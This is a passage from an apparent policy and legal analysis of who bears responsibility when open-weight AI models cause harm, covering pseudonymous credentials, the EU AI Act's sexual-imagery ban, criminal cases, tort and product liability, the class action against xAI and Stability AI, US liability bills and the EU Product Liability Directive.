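One way to meet both is to give the person a different pseudonym on each website. If *s* is the secret on the phone, *v* is the name of the website and *H* is a hash function, the phone computes

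*N* = *H*(*s*, *v*).

It sends *N* to the website with a zero-knowledge proof that *N* comes from the secret in a valid credential. The same person always has the same *N* on that website, so they can't open many accounts there or return under a new name after a ban. Their *N* is different on another website, and nobody without the secret can tell that both come from the same person.

Companies and governments have since put parts of this into practice. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to stop anyone enrolling twice. It launched in the United States in May 2025, the same month Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete biometric data it had collected in Kenya. Google added zero-knowledge age proofs to its Wallet app in 2025 and published the code that July. The European Commission released a design for an age-checking app the same month, and five countries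 agreed to test it. By law, EU member states must offer a digital identity wallet that lets people share selected facts about themselves by the end of 2026.

A credential shows that somebody enrolled, but that person may have lent it to a friend, sold it, handed it to an AI agent or had it stolen. Limiting each person to one credential discourages selling, because the seller can't simply get another.

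These credentials are also a poor tool for finding a culprit, because they are designed to hide who people are. Someone who lost money by following the home-office advice could ask the website to ban its author, but couldn't use *N* to find out whom to sue. A trusted body could hold the names and reveal them under a court order, but users would then have to trust it to resist hackers and political pressure.

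Nor do credentials restrict what people do at home. A downloaded model runs whether or not its user has one.

### Who stands behind a text

A credential can also identify its holder. Suppose the private person signs the home-office post with a key that a bank has linked to their identity. Readers can then check that the key's holder approved this exact text, but they can't tell whether that person typed every word, pasted in the tax copy's answer or signed the post without reading it.

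A personal signature shows who takes responsibility for a text but not how it was made. Signed metadata from an image generator, by contrast, is a claim about the picture's origin. A website's "verified human" badge on a post shows only that a human signed up for the account, though readers may well assume that a human wrote the post.

Holding someone accountable for a text often requires only knowing who vouched for it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Under American court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made reasonable enquiries, and these lawyers kept defending the invented decisions after the court questioned them. The judge could decide who was responsible without a watermark or the model's logs.

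Likewise, the tax office can hold the private person to their tax return without finding out which model they used.

A signature can meet all three conditions for standing behind the claim "I published this text". The signer knows that they approved the text, can show this to a sceptic, and risks their reputation if they deny it. But this works mainly for people who want to be believed, and someone posting a fake sexual image has strong reasons not to sign it.

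### Whether the EU's imagery ban reaches private people

Running a model at home doesn't exempt anyone from laws on fraud, threats or defamation. Sexual images raise a harder legal question, because a person can wrong someone by making a picture even if they never share it.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The provisions, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, apply to placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for larger companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

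Providers break the rule if their system is intended to produce such images. They also break it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images without significant technical changes, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A *deployer* breaks it only by using the system to make such material.

The Act's definition of a deployer probably excludes most private people, because it leaves out anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Another provision exempts people engaged in purely personal activity from the Act's obligations for deployers. The ban therefore probably doesn't apply to someone who makes a fake nude picture of a neighbour on a home PC and keeps it, even though the picture is exactly the kind the ban describes.

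A lawyer could argue that the exemption ends when the person posts the picture. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing personal information on an open website wasn't a purely personal activity under data-protection law, and the AI Act uses similar language. But the Commission exempts most private people who post deepfakes from the labelling duty, so a narrower reading of the same exemption here would be awkward for it.

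Another argument is that someone who trains an image model on the neighbour's photographs and builds a system around it has become a provider, and the personal-use exemption doesn't protect providers. As with a chatbot built at home, this stretches the Act's definition of a provider. No court has ruled on either argument, as the ban is only days old.

The ban is more likely to affect private individuals by removing ready-made "nudify" apps from the market. It may not cover model weights posted on their own to a hosting site, because it applies to AI systems, not models. Someone with the skill could still assemble their own system.

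National criminal law therefore matters more for home users, and it varies. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing fake sexual images without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 also concerns publication. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further in England and Wales by making it an offence to create such an image of an adult, even if nobody else sees it.

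### How investigators found people who made images at home

In May 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, for producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of children. They alleged that he had made thousands of images with the open image model Stable Diffusion and sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram.

Investigators found him after Instagram reported his account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes such reports to the police. They didn't find him through a watermark or the model's developer. Officers then searched his home and examined his laptop, where, according to prosecutors, they found the images and evidence of the prompts he had used.

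In February 2025 the judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed the dismissal, and the other charges remained. The ruling concerned AI-generated images. American law treats photographs of real children far more strictly.

A British court sentenced Hugh Nelson of Bolton to 18 years in October 2024 for offences that included using a 3D-modelling program with AI features to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. Police caught him after he offered in an online chat room to make a character for an undercover officer.

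Both men came to police attention through their dealings with other people. Their prosecutions show that police can find a local user without any signal from the model if the person leaves a trail elsewhere. An account opened with false details and used through an anonymising network would make the user much harder to find. The prosecutions don't show how many home users escape detection, because someone who never shares an image is much less likely to appear in a court case.

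### What identification would cost everyone else

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. It found no meaningful fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign websites.

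A similar rule for AI models would affect many people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone may choose a local model because they want to ask about an illness, an abusive partner or their immigration status without creating a record. If they had to show identification to download the weights, the host would have a list with their name on it.

Even an age bracket can worry people who depend on anonymity, because it gives websites one more detail for telling users apart. Ageless Linux reports that some users of Whonix, a privacy-focused operating system, called a proposal to add an age bracket "a privacy disaster". AB 1043 doesn't require anyone to verify their age, but EFF still maintains that it is unconstitutional.

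Identity checks also exclude people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many more have documents that a foreign website wouldn't recognise. Local models could be especially useful to some of them, because a small one needs no subscription and can run offline.

A check at download would impose these burdens while doing very little to tie use to a person, because one leaked copy is enough to defeat it. A check on computer rentals is easier to justify, since cloud companies already know most of their customers and only the largest models require rented computers. It could apply only to unusually large rentals, so ordinary customers would be unaffected.

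The case for requiring people to publish under their real names is weaker because courts can already order platforms to disclose what they know about an account after a specific complaint. Platforms usually hold some such information. Disclosure wouldn't identify every offender, and an identified one may have no money to compensate the victim. But it would limit the intrusion to people accused of causing harm, and anyone who wants readers to trust a post could still sign it.

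## When the developer is liable for what users do

A victim who can't find the user, or can't get any money from them, may sue the developer instead, which is easier to identify and usually has some money. *Tort law* lets people claim compensation for wrongs without having a contract with the wrongdoer. The victim normally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, or released a defective product, and that this caused their loss.

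Stanford Law School quotes its professor Mark Lemley as saying that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The deployer may then have a claim against the company that trained the model, though a lot depends on any fine-tuning the deployer did. In the tax case, the client would therefore claim against the accountancy firm.

The tax case involves an honest mistake that cost somebody money. Courts treat physical injury differently, so this section also uses a second example. Suppose a man downloads the same chat model, removes its refusals at home and uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers. Equipment fails and a patient is injured. The patient has never heard of the developer, and the attacker has no money.

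### Duties to strangers

American courts usually accept that people must take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical injury, even to strangers. They are much more reluctant to require this when the only loss is money, because one mistake can cost an unlimited number of people money. The private person with the wrong tax answer would therefore probably lose against the developer at this first step. The client has a better claim against the firm, which agreed to advise them.

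Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury, but only if a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A chatbot that persuaded a pensioner to hand over her savings might qualify, but a wrong answer about a home office almost certainly wouldn't.

The injured patient has a stronger claim that the developer owed them a duty, but the developer is connected to the injury only through a criminal's act. In 2001 New York's highest court ruled in *Hamilton v. Beretta* that gun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained handguns no duty of care in how they marketed and distributed their guns. The court thought the link between makers and victims was too remote, and it worried about unlimited liability. An open-weight developer could make the same argument. Other states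 define duty more broadly and consider the criminal's role when deciding causation.

### Whether the release was careless

Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in 1947. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

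*B* < *PL*.

In practice, this means comparing the cost of the precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose that an attack like the one on the hospital causes $50 million of damage and that the chat model creates a 2% chance of one. Removing certain text from the training data would cost $300,000 and halve that chance, preventing an expected loss of $500,000, so leaving the text in looks careless.

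The answer changes if the precaution is weak. If refusals cost the same $300,000 but a determined attacker can remove them in an afternoon, they might cut the chance of harm only from 2% to 1.95%, which prevents $25,000 in expected losses. Similarly, if four out of five attackers would use another company's open model instead, removing the text prevents only $100,000 in expected losses, and a court might excuse the developer for leaving it in. No jury has numbers this precise, but lawyers on both sides will argue about each estimate.

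A developer could also point out that its competitors take no more care than it does. In their review, Casper and colleagues found few published tests of what happens when someone tampers with an open model. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't decisive. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, though few tugs carried radios at the time.

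Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI products, partly because negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. This matters for open weights because a developer that gives a model away earns nothing from most of its uses. Under *strict liability*, which doesn't require carelessness, the developer could still have to pay for the harm those uses cause.

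Negligence is hard to prove when a company made the important decisions internally. Ramakrishnan proposes a *malfunction doctrine*, under which a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model had behaved much like a criminal or plainly failed to perform as safely as people could expect. This would help the patient less than someone harmed by an unmodified model, because a jury can infer little about how carefully the developer built the original from a copy with its refusals removed.

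### Whether the model was a defective product

Under American product liability law, a business that sells or otherwise distributes a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes. A product can be defective because of its design or inadequate warnings. For design defects, many states require the victim to show that a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the danger. Courts usually ask whether the defect existed when the product left the maker's control.

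Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the activities that raise problems for the scope of product liability, along with storing and transmitting weights, giving selected people private access, and using a model inside the company. A product is traditionally defined as a physical object that a business distributes commercially, and model weights released for free fit that definition badly. Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability pays special attention to consumers' interests, which is a problem here because the patient was not a consumer of the model.

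There are good arguments that product liability could apply to open-weight models. American product liability law already covers some goods that businesses give away, such as free samples, and courts have extended it to electricity. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of a chatbot app. The judge also let claims proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, a role closer to that of a company whose model is used in someone else's app. But the ruling came at an early stage and concerned a commercial service, so an open-weight developer could still argue that it published information rather than supplied a product.

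Even if the chat model is a product, its user altered it. New York's courts have dealt with similar facts involving machines:

- In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a worker injured his hand. The maker wasn't liable for the design, even though it knew that the factory wanted to use the machine that way.
- In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a maker can be liable if it deliberately builds a product to work without its safety feature.
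- In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), somebody had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The court held that a maker may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard, even if the removal defeats a claim about the design.

A developer would compare trained refusals to the safety gate in *Robinson*. A victim would cite *Lopez*, since developers publish weights so that people can change them, and refusals are easy to remove. The duty to warn in *Liriano* wouldn't help the patient much, because the hospital's attacker removed the refusals on purpose. A warning that fine-tuning removes refusals is more useful to the accountancy firm.

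The patient would also have to name a better design. A model trained without the dangerous material is a plausible candidate, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this can work for some subjects. Keeping the weights private is harder to present as a design, because courts are wary of claims that would replace one kind of product with another. The developer would answer that its customers wanted a model they could run themselves.

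### Whether the user's act breaks the chain

Causation has two parts. *Factual cause* means that the injury would not have happened without the developer's wrong. *Proximate cause* means that the connection between the wrong and the injury is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible.

Factual cause is already hard to prove with open models. The patient has to prove that the attacker used a copy of this particular model and that a more careful release would have prevented the attack. If the attacker had three equally good models on his disk, the patient may be unable to prove the second point. In a civil case, the patient needs to show only that each fact is more likely than not. A watermark detector whose flags are right 78% of the time would meet that standard arithmetically, but judges are uneasy about deciding a case on a statistic alone, and few attacks leave behind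 a long text to test.

A third party's deliberate crime used to be a strong reason for courts to find that a defendant's carelessness hadn't legally caused the harm. Modern American courts usually ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. A hotel that leaves a guest's door unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. If the only reason to train a model to refuse requests is to stop attackers, a developer that carelessly omits that training is in a similar position.

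A developer will struggle to claim that it didn't foresee fine-tuning for harm. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines has warned publicly that refusals don't last. But foreseeing a general kind of misuse isn't enough to make a developer liable. Kitchen knife sellers can foresee stabbings, and courts don't normally hold them liable. The patient still has to show that the developer should have taken a precaution that would have made a difference.

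### Whether the developer knowingly helped

A victim can also claim that the developer shares responsibility for the user's wrongdoing. This is called *secondary liability*, and one form is *aiding and abetting*. Three recent Supreme Court decisions have made such claims harder to bring against companies that supply something to the general public.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies under an anti-terrorism law because the Islamic State used their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had given the group the same service as everybody else.

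In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to its drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. It reasoned that gun makers don't aid illegal sales merely by knowing that some dealers will break the law and doing too little to stop them. The Court also gave little weight to the design of guns that appealed to cartels, since many law-abiding people bought them too.

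*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned an internet provider whose customers pirated music. The Court ruled that continuing to serve customers known to infringe copyright doesn't make a provider liable for their infringement. The provider is liable only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

None of these cases involved AI, and each arose under a particular statute or body of law, but they fit a developer's position fairly well. The maker of a general chat model gives the attacker the same file it gives millions of other people and knows nothing about him. It is even less involved in his conduct than Cox was in its customers' conduct, because Cox received complaints about particular accounts and could have closed them.

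If someone modifies a model and uploads a copy named and advertised for writing ransomware, it is easy to allege that they encouraged the crime and tailored the model to it. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held file-sharing companies responsible for their users' copyright infringement because they had promoted their software for that purpose. The Court added that failing to build filters wouldn't be enough without other evidence of intent.

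Artists have already accused Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, of inducing users to infringe their copyright. Stability AI (2024) replied in its motion to dismiss that the artists had shown neither an improper aim nor any infringement by third parties. Judge William Orrick let the claim proceed that August, partly because the company's then chief executive had boasted that the model compressed an enormous collection of images into a small file that could recreate them. The company has had a better argument since *Cox*. BakerHostetler's *Andersen v. Stability AI* gives March 2026 as the scheduled end of fact discovery, the stage at which the parties collect evidence.

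### The class action over sexual images of children

A more serious case now tests most of these doctrines on open weights. In March 2026, three young people from Tennessee sued Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California (Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026)). In July, two more plaintiffs joined the suit, and the amended complaint also added Stability AI as a defendant. All five plaintiffs sued under pseudonyms.

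The plaintiffs say that men they knew used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them as minors into sexual images. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), they accuse the companies of negligence, defective design, producing child sexual abuse material, benefiting from sex trafficking ventures and creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms bringing the case, says it covers two nationwide classes of people who had images of themselves as minors altered by users, one for images altered with xAI's chatbot Grok and the other for images altered with apps built on Stability AI's models.

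The two new plaintiffs' allegations concern Grok, a service that SpaceXAI hosts. One says her stepfather used it to make about 7,000 images and videos from a single photograph. She says SpaceXAI reported him to the authorities only once and then ignored requests for his internet address. The company had his prompts on its own servers, so these claims concern what it knew and failed to do.

Stability AI had no such view of its users. The claims against it come from the three original plaintiffs, who allege that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on the company's image tools. That puts two parties between Stability AI and the victims, the app's maker and the man who used it. The plaintiffs therefore concentrate on what the company did before release:

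- It trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a collection that contained abuse images. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* cites a 2023 Stanford study that traced this to the unguided copying of material from the web.
- It filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2, which shows that it knew how to reduce the danger.
- It dropped those restrictions in later versions after users complained.
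- It could foresee that people would use models capable of sexual images to make images of children.

Version 2 is unusually good evidence of a reasonable alternative design, because Stability AI built and released it. Michigan Public also describes research which found that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content than version 2, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. The popularity figures help the plaintiffs' claim that the company chose profit over safety, but Stability AI could also use them to argue that the filter made the model worse for lawful users.

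The plaintiffs' case depends largely on which model the app used. If it was an early version, the filter was loosened too late to matter, and the plaintiffs must rely on the original training data. They would also have to show who released the model, since another company, Runway, published the popular version 1.5. If the app used a later version, the loosened filter is central to the case, but Stability AI can ask whether the app's maker had fine-tuned the model to produce sexual images anyway.

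The secondary-liability claims look weaker. The trafficking law covers a company that knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture it knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. "Should have known" is easier to prove than the standard in *Taamneh*, but a company and an unknown user of a downloaded model are hard to describe as taking part in the same venture. Masha's Law lets victims of certain federal child-exploitation crimes claim at least $150,000 each. To apply it to Stability AI, a court would have to accept that the company committed such a crime, even though someone else generated the images with their own copy of the model.

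Stability AI told NPR that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong". In court, the company could argue that the criminals broke the chain of causation and that it knew nothing about them.

Stability AI might also rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability as the publisher of other people's content. Courts disagree about how it applies to generative AI. In *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to apply the protection to advertisements that Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped to write. On the same day, the judge applied it in a companion case about Meta's algorithms promoting advertisements. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs lost anyway. Katten's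 *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the first ruling took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and doesn't bind other courts. Section 230 is also an awkward fit for a released model, because Stability AI didn't publish the abuser's pictures.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the claims against Stability AI can proceed. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports a 30 July ruling that let plaintiffs remain anonymous in a different suit against xAI.

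### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want to resolve some of this uncertainty through statutes. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that hack computer systems. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, summarised his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

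Hawley's bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. On the morning of 1 October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described the bill as forthcoming. By that evening, Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it.

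Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Under this approach, the person who attacked the hospital would plainly be liable. The developer's liability would depend on whether a court regarded publishing the weights as part of the design, and on how dangerous the developer knew the weights were.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing tort law could deal with many such cases. But he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, and warned that criminal laws may not work well because they require proof of intent. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

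A week later, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan presented a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The most detailed proposal is an older U.S. Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Hawley introduced with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. The last ground would not require carelessness and would also cover foreseeable misuse.

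Three features of the bill would matter a great deal for open weights. It covers "distribution" as well as sale, so a free release wouldn't automatically be exempt. Its definition of harm includes financial loss, so the private person in the tax case could at least meet the harm requirement. And it defines a *deployer* as anyone who uses a system, including for personal purposes, so it would cover people who run models at home.

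The bill makes a deployer liable as a developer if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. The original developer is not strictly liable if a substantial modification was the only cause of the harm, though it could still be liable for carelessness. But a change counts as substantial only if the developer did not authorise it and could not reasonably have anticipated it. Open licences usually authorise any change, and fine-tuning is easy to anticipate. Read literally, the bill could therefore leave the chat model's developer strictly liable for a defect that somebody else introduced, unless its licence prohibited the change and a court found that the developer could not reasonably have anticipated it.

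The accountancy firm, as the deployer, might have to pay for the mistakes of an anonymous hobbyist who substantially modified the model. The bill counts such a person as a developer, and it lets a victim recover from the deployer if the developer is bankrupt, outside the court's reach or otherwise can't be made to answer. The firm could claim the money back from the hobbyist only if it found them.

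PolicyRisk's *S. 2937* shows that two more senators cosponsored the bill in March 2026. ModernAction's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as waiting in the Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled. None of these proposals is law.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, shows how easily such rules can prevent open release. Nobel and colleagues explain that its safety and monitoring duties would have continued after release, and that developers of open models couldn't have met them. The governor vetoed the bill.

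### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, will apply to products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November 2026, so the older rules probably apply to that release, even if somebody downloads it in 2027.

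Liability under the new directive doesn't depend on carelessness. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

**The directive explicitly defines software as a product**, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its recitals include AI systems. The recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book or bare source code, but don't mention model weights. A court could treat weights as software, since they determine what a program does, or as a component of a larger product. A developer would argue that they are only information.

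**The manufacturer's control can continue after sale.** A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, whether that is software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification. The manufacturer has control if it "authorises or consents to" changes by others, or if it can supply updates.

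This wording is hard to apply to open models. A developer can publish an improved version but can't install it on anyone's computer. An open licence expressly authorises changes, so a victim could argue that every fine-tune stays within the developer's control. The developer could answer that the directive's recitals say that merely making it technically possible to connect other components isn't consent. But that passage concerns adding components, and no court has decided whether it helps a developer whose licence permits rewriting the whole model.

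**A person who substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer.** This applies if they change it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service commercially. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Unlike the AI Act, which usually uses a computing threshold to decide when a modifier becomes a provider, this test has no such threshold, so even a tiny fine-tune that removes refusals could count. It is less likely to count if the original developer's risk assessment foresaw that change.

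**Some open-source software is exempt.** The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company can supply a product commercially without charging for it, so free weights aren't automatically exempt. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service is probably acting commercially. Its licence may also be too restrictive to count as open source, as Kimi K3's probably is.

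The table applies these rules to the tax case, assuming that all the releases take place in the EU after 9 December.

| Party | Is it a manufacturer under the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| Company that released the chat model | Probably, if the release was commercial and weights count as software or a component |
| Hobbyist who shared the tax copy | No, if this had nothing to do with a business |
| Accountancy firm | Probably, if it builds the chatbot and offers it to clients under its own name |
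| Private person | No, because they don't supply the system or use it commercially |

If a firm builds its chatbot from software that a hobbyist shared outside any business, the firm, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in that software. This gives the firm a reason to test what it downloads.

Even so, the directive wouldn't require anyone to pay compensation for the wrong tax answer. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not financial loss alone. The client could still sue the firm under their contract.

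The directive covers the patient's injury, but the patient would struggle to prove that the model was defective. Whether a product is defective depends partly on how people can reasonably be expected to use it. That includes some misuse, but the recitals limit it to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and removing a model's refusals in order to attack a hospital almost certainly is unreasonable. If the patient did prove a defect, the attacker's crime wouldn't reduce what the developer owed, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction merely on the ground that a third party contributed to the damage.

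The directive also makes evidence easier to get. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant records if the victim has a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could help with a developer's training records, but they wouldn't recover logs that a home user has deleted.

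### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. These claims follow national law, which in some countries covers losses that product liability leaves out. The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. That link can be very hard for an outsider to prove.

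The proposal would have applied the presumption to private users only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. The presumption wouldn't have applied to someone who merely asked the tax copy a question, but it probably would have applied to the hospital's attacker.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law would still have decided which losses counted, so the directive wouldn't have given users a right to compensation for every bad tax answer. It would have helped most when the victim could show carelessness but not its effect on the model.

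Recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in an October 2026 interview that companies' experiments could harm people and businesses that existing rules don't fully protect. He named the MEPs Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. In the same programme, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Benifei discussed the case for a new European approach. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Commission has made no new proposal so far.

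The calls for a new law are more about accidents during companies' own tests than about downloaded models. A revived directive would still have to address open weights, because a presumption of causation is much easier to justify against a company that ran the system than against one that published its weights two years earlier.

### What a licence can exclude

Most open licences say that the developer supplies the model "as is", without any warranty, and isn't liable for damage. Apache 2.0 includes both terms, but makes an exception where the law requires one, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

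Such a disclaimer can be effective against someone who accepts the licence. If the accountancy firm loses clients because the chat model performs badly, it will probably have to bear the loss itself. Courts generally let businesses divide commercial risks between them, especially when one paid nothing.

A disclaimer in the licence can't take away the claims of people who never accepted it, such as the patient and the girls in the altered photographs. American courts also generally refuse to let sellers disclaim product liability for physical injury. The new EU directive goes further and forbids contracts that exclude or limit the liability it creates. The AI LEAD Act would make waivers and unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, including those in a developer's standard terms.

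Some licences, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, also contain an *indemnity*, a promise by the user to cover the developer's costs if somebody else sues. This might be valuable if the accountancy firm caused the problem, but it would be worthless if the hospital's attacker did.

A ban on harmful use can help show that the developer didn't mean to encourage crime, which matters in a case about secondary liability. But a list of forbidden uses also shows what the developer foresaw, and a victim who claims negligence may quote it to the jury.

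### When a safety claim creates liability

A developer can also be liable for what it says about a model. If the developer tells the accountancy firm that the model "refuses 96% of harmful requests" and the true figure is 60%, the firm may have a claim for misrepresentation or for breach of an express warranty. The firm would normally have to show that the statement influenced its decision. The patient never read the model card, so a false figure in it would be of little use to them under these rules.

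Public authorities can act against a developer even when no customer has been injured. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Ohm told the Senate hearing that this power could be a basis for holding AI companies accountable. In 2025 the agency took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when its accuracy in independent tests was 53%. The resulting order forbids such claims unless the company has reliable evidence for them. A developer that advertised an inflated refusal rate for an open-weight model would raise the same issue, and anyone could download the model and check the claim.

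Vague praise is legally safer for the developer because American courts often dismiss phrases such as "industry-leading safety" as *puffery*, meaning talk that no sensible buyer would rely on. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer a slogan to a number. The narrow statement suggested earlier for the chat model, which names the file, the dates and the safeguard that failed, exposes the developer to more checking. But if it is true, it gives a court little to call misleading.

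Under the EU directive, whether a product is defective can also depend on how the manufacturer presents it. If the developer advertises the chat model as safe for children, people may be entitled to expect it to be safer than a model released for research. A clear warning that fine-tuning weakens refusals lowers those expectations, but it can't excuse every danger.

Testing also creates legal risk. A developer that fine-tunes its own model to test its potential for harm and publishes the result has created evidence that it foresaw the misuse. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and wants government or neutral experts to check developers' work before release. A developer that skips the tests can still be liable, since negligence covers risks it should have discovered, but a victim would then have to prove what the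 tests would have found.

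## Whether responsibility should follow control

Liability for an open-weight model currently depends on the country, the type of injury and sometimes the wording of a licence. In 2026, several people argued for starting from the simpler principle that each party should answer for the choices it controlled.

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should be responsible for what it controls. A developer controls a model's training, testing and release. A repository controls what it tells people about a model's origin and which files it checks. A company that builds a product controls what data and tools the model can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. Several parties can share responsibility for one incident, because each had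 a different chance to prevent it.

Responsibility follows control in Buytaert's own software, Drupal. If someone runs a fraudulent website on it, the site's owner is responsible, not the volunteers who wrote the code. But the volunteers do control how they handle a security flaw, so they keep it private until they have a fix and then tell site owners to upgrade.

Slater draws a similar lesson from California's age-signal law, but argues that a party's duties should reflect what it actually knows as well as what it controls. He thinks lawmakers shouldn't broadly require developers to monitor what other people do with their work, though he doesn't want to exempt open developers altogether.

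In the tax case, the original developer would answer for its tests and its decision to release the chat model. The modifier would answer for the fine-tuning and the description on the upload page, and the accountancy firm for giving clients unchecked answers. The private person would answer for relying on the tax copy without looking up the rule.

### What the principle assumes

The principle rests on three premises:

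1. Outsiders can tell which party made which choice.
2. The party that controlled a choice could have made the harm less likely, and parties without control couldn't.
3. Holding that party responsible gives it a reason to choose well and gives the victim someone to turn to.

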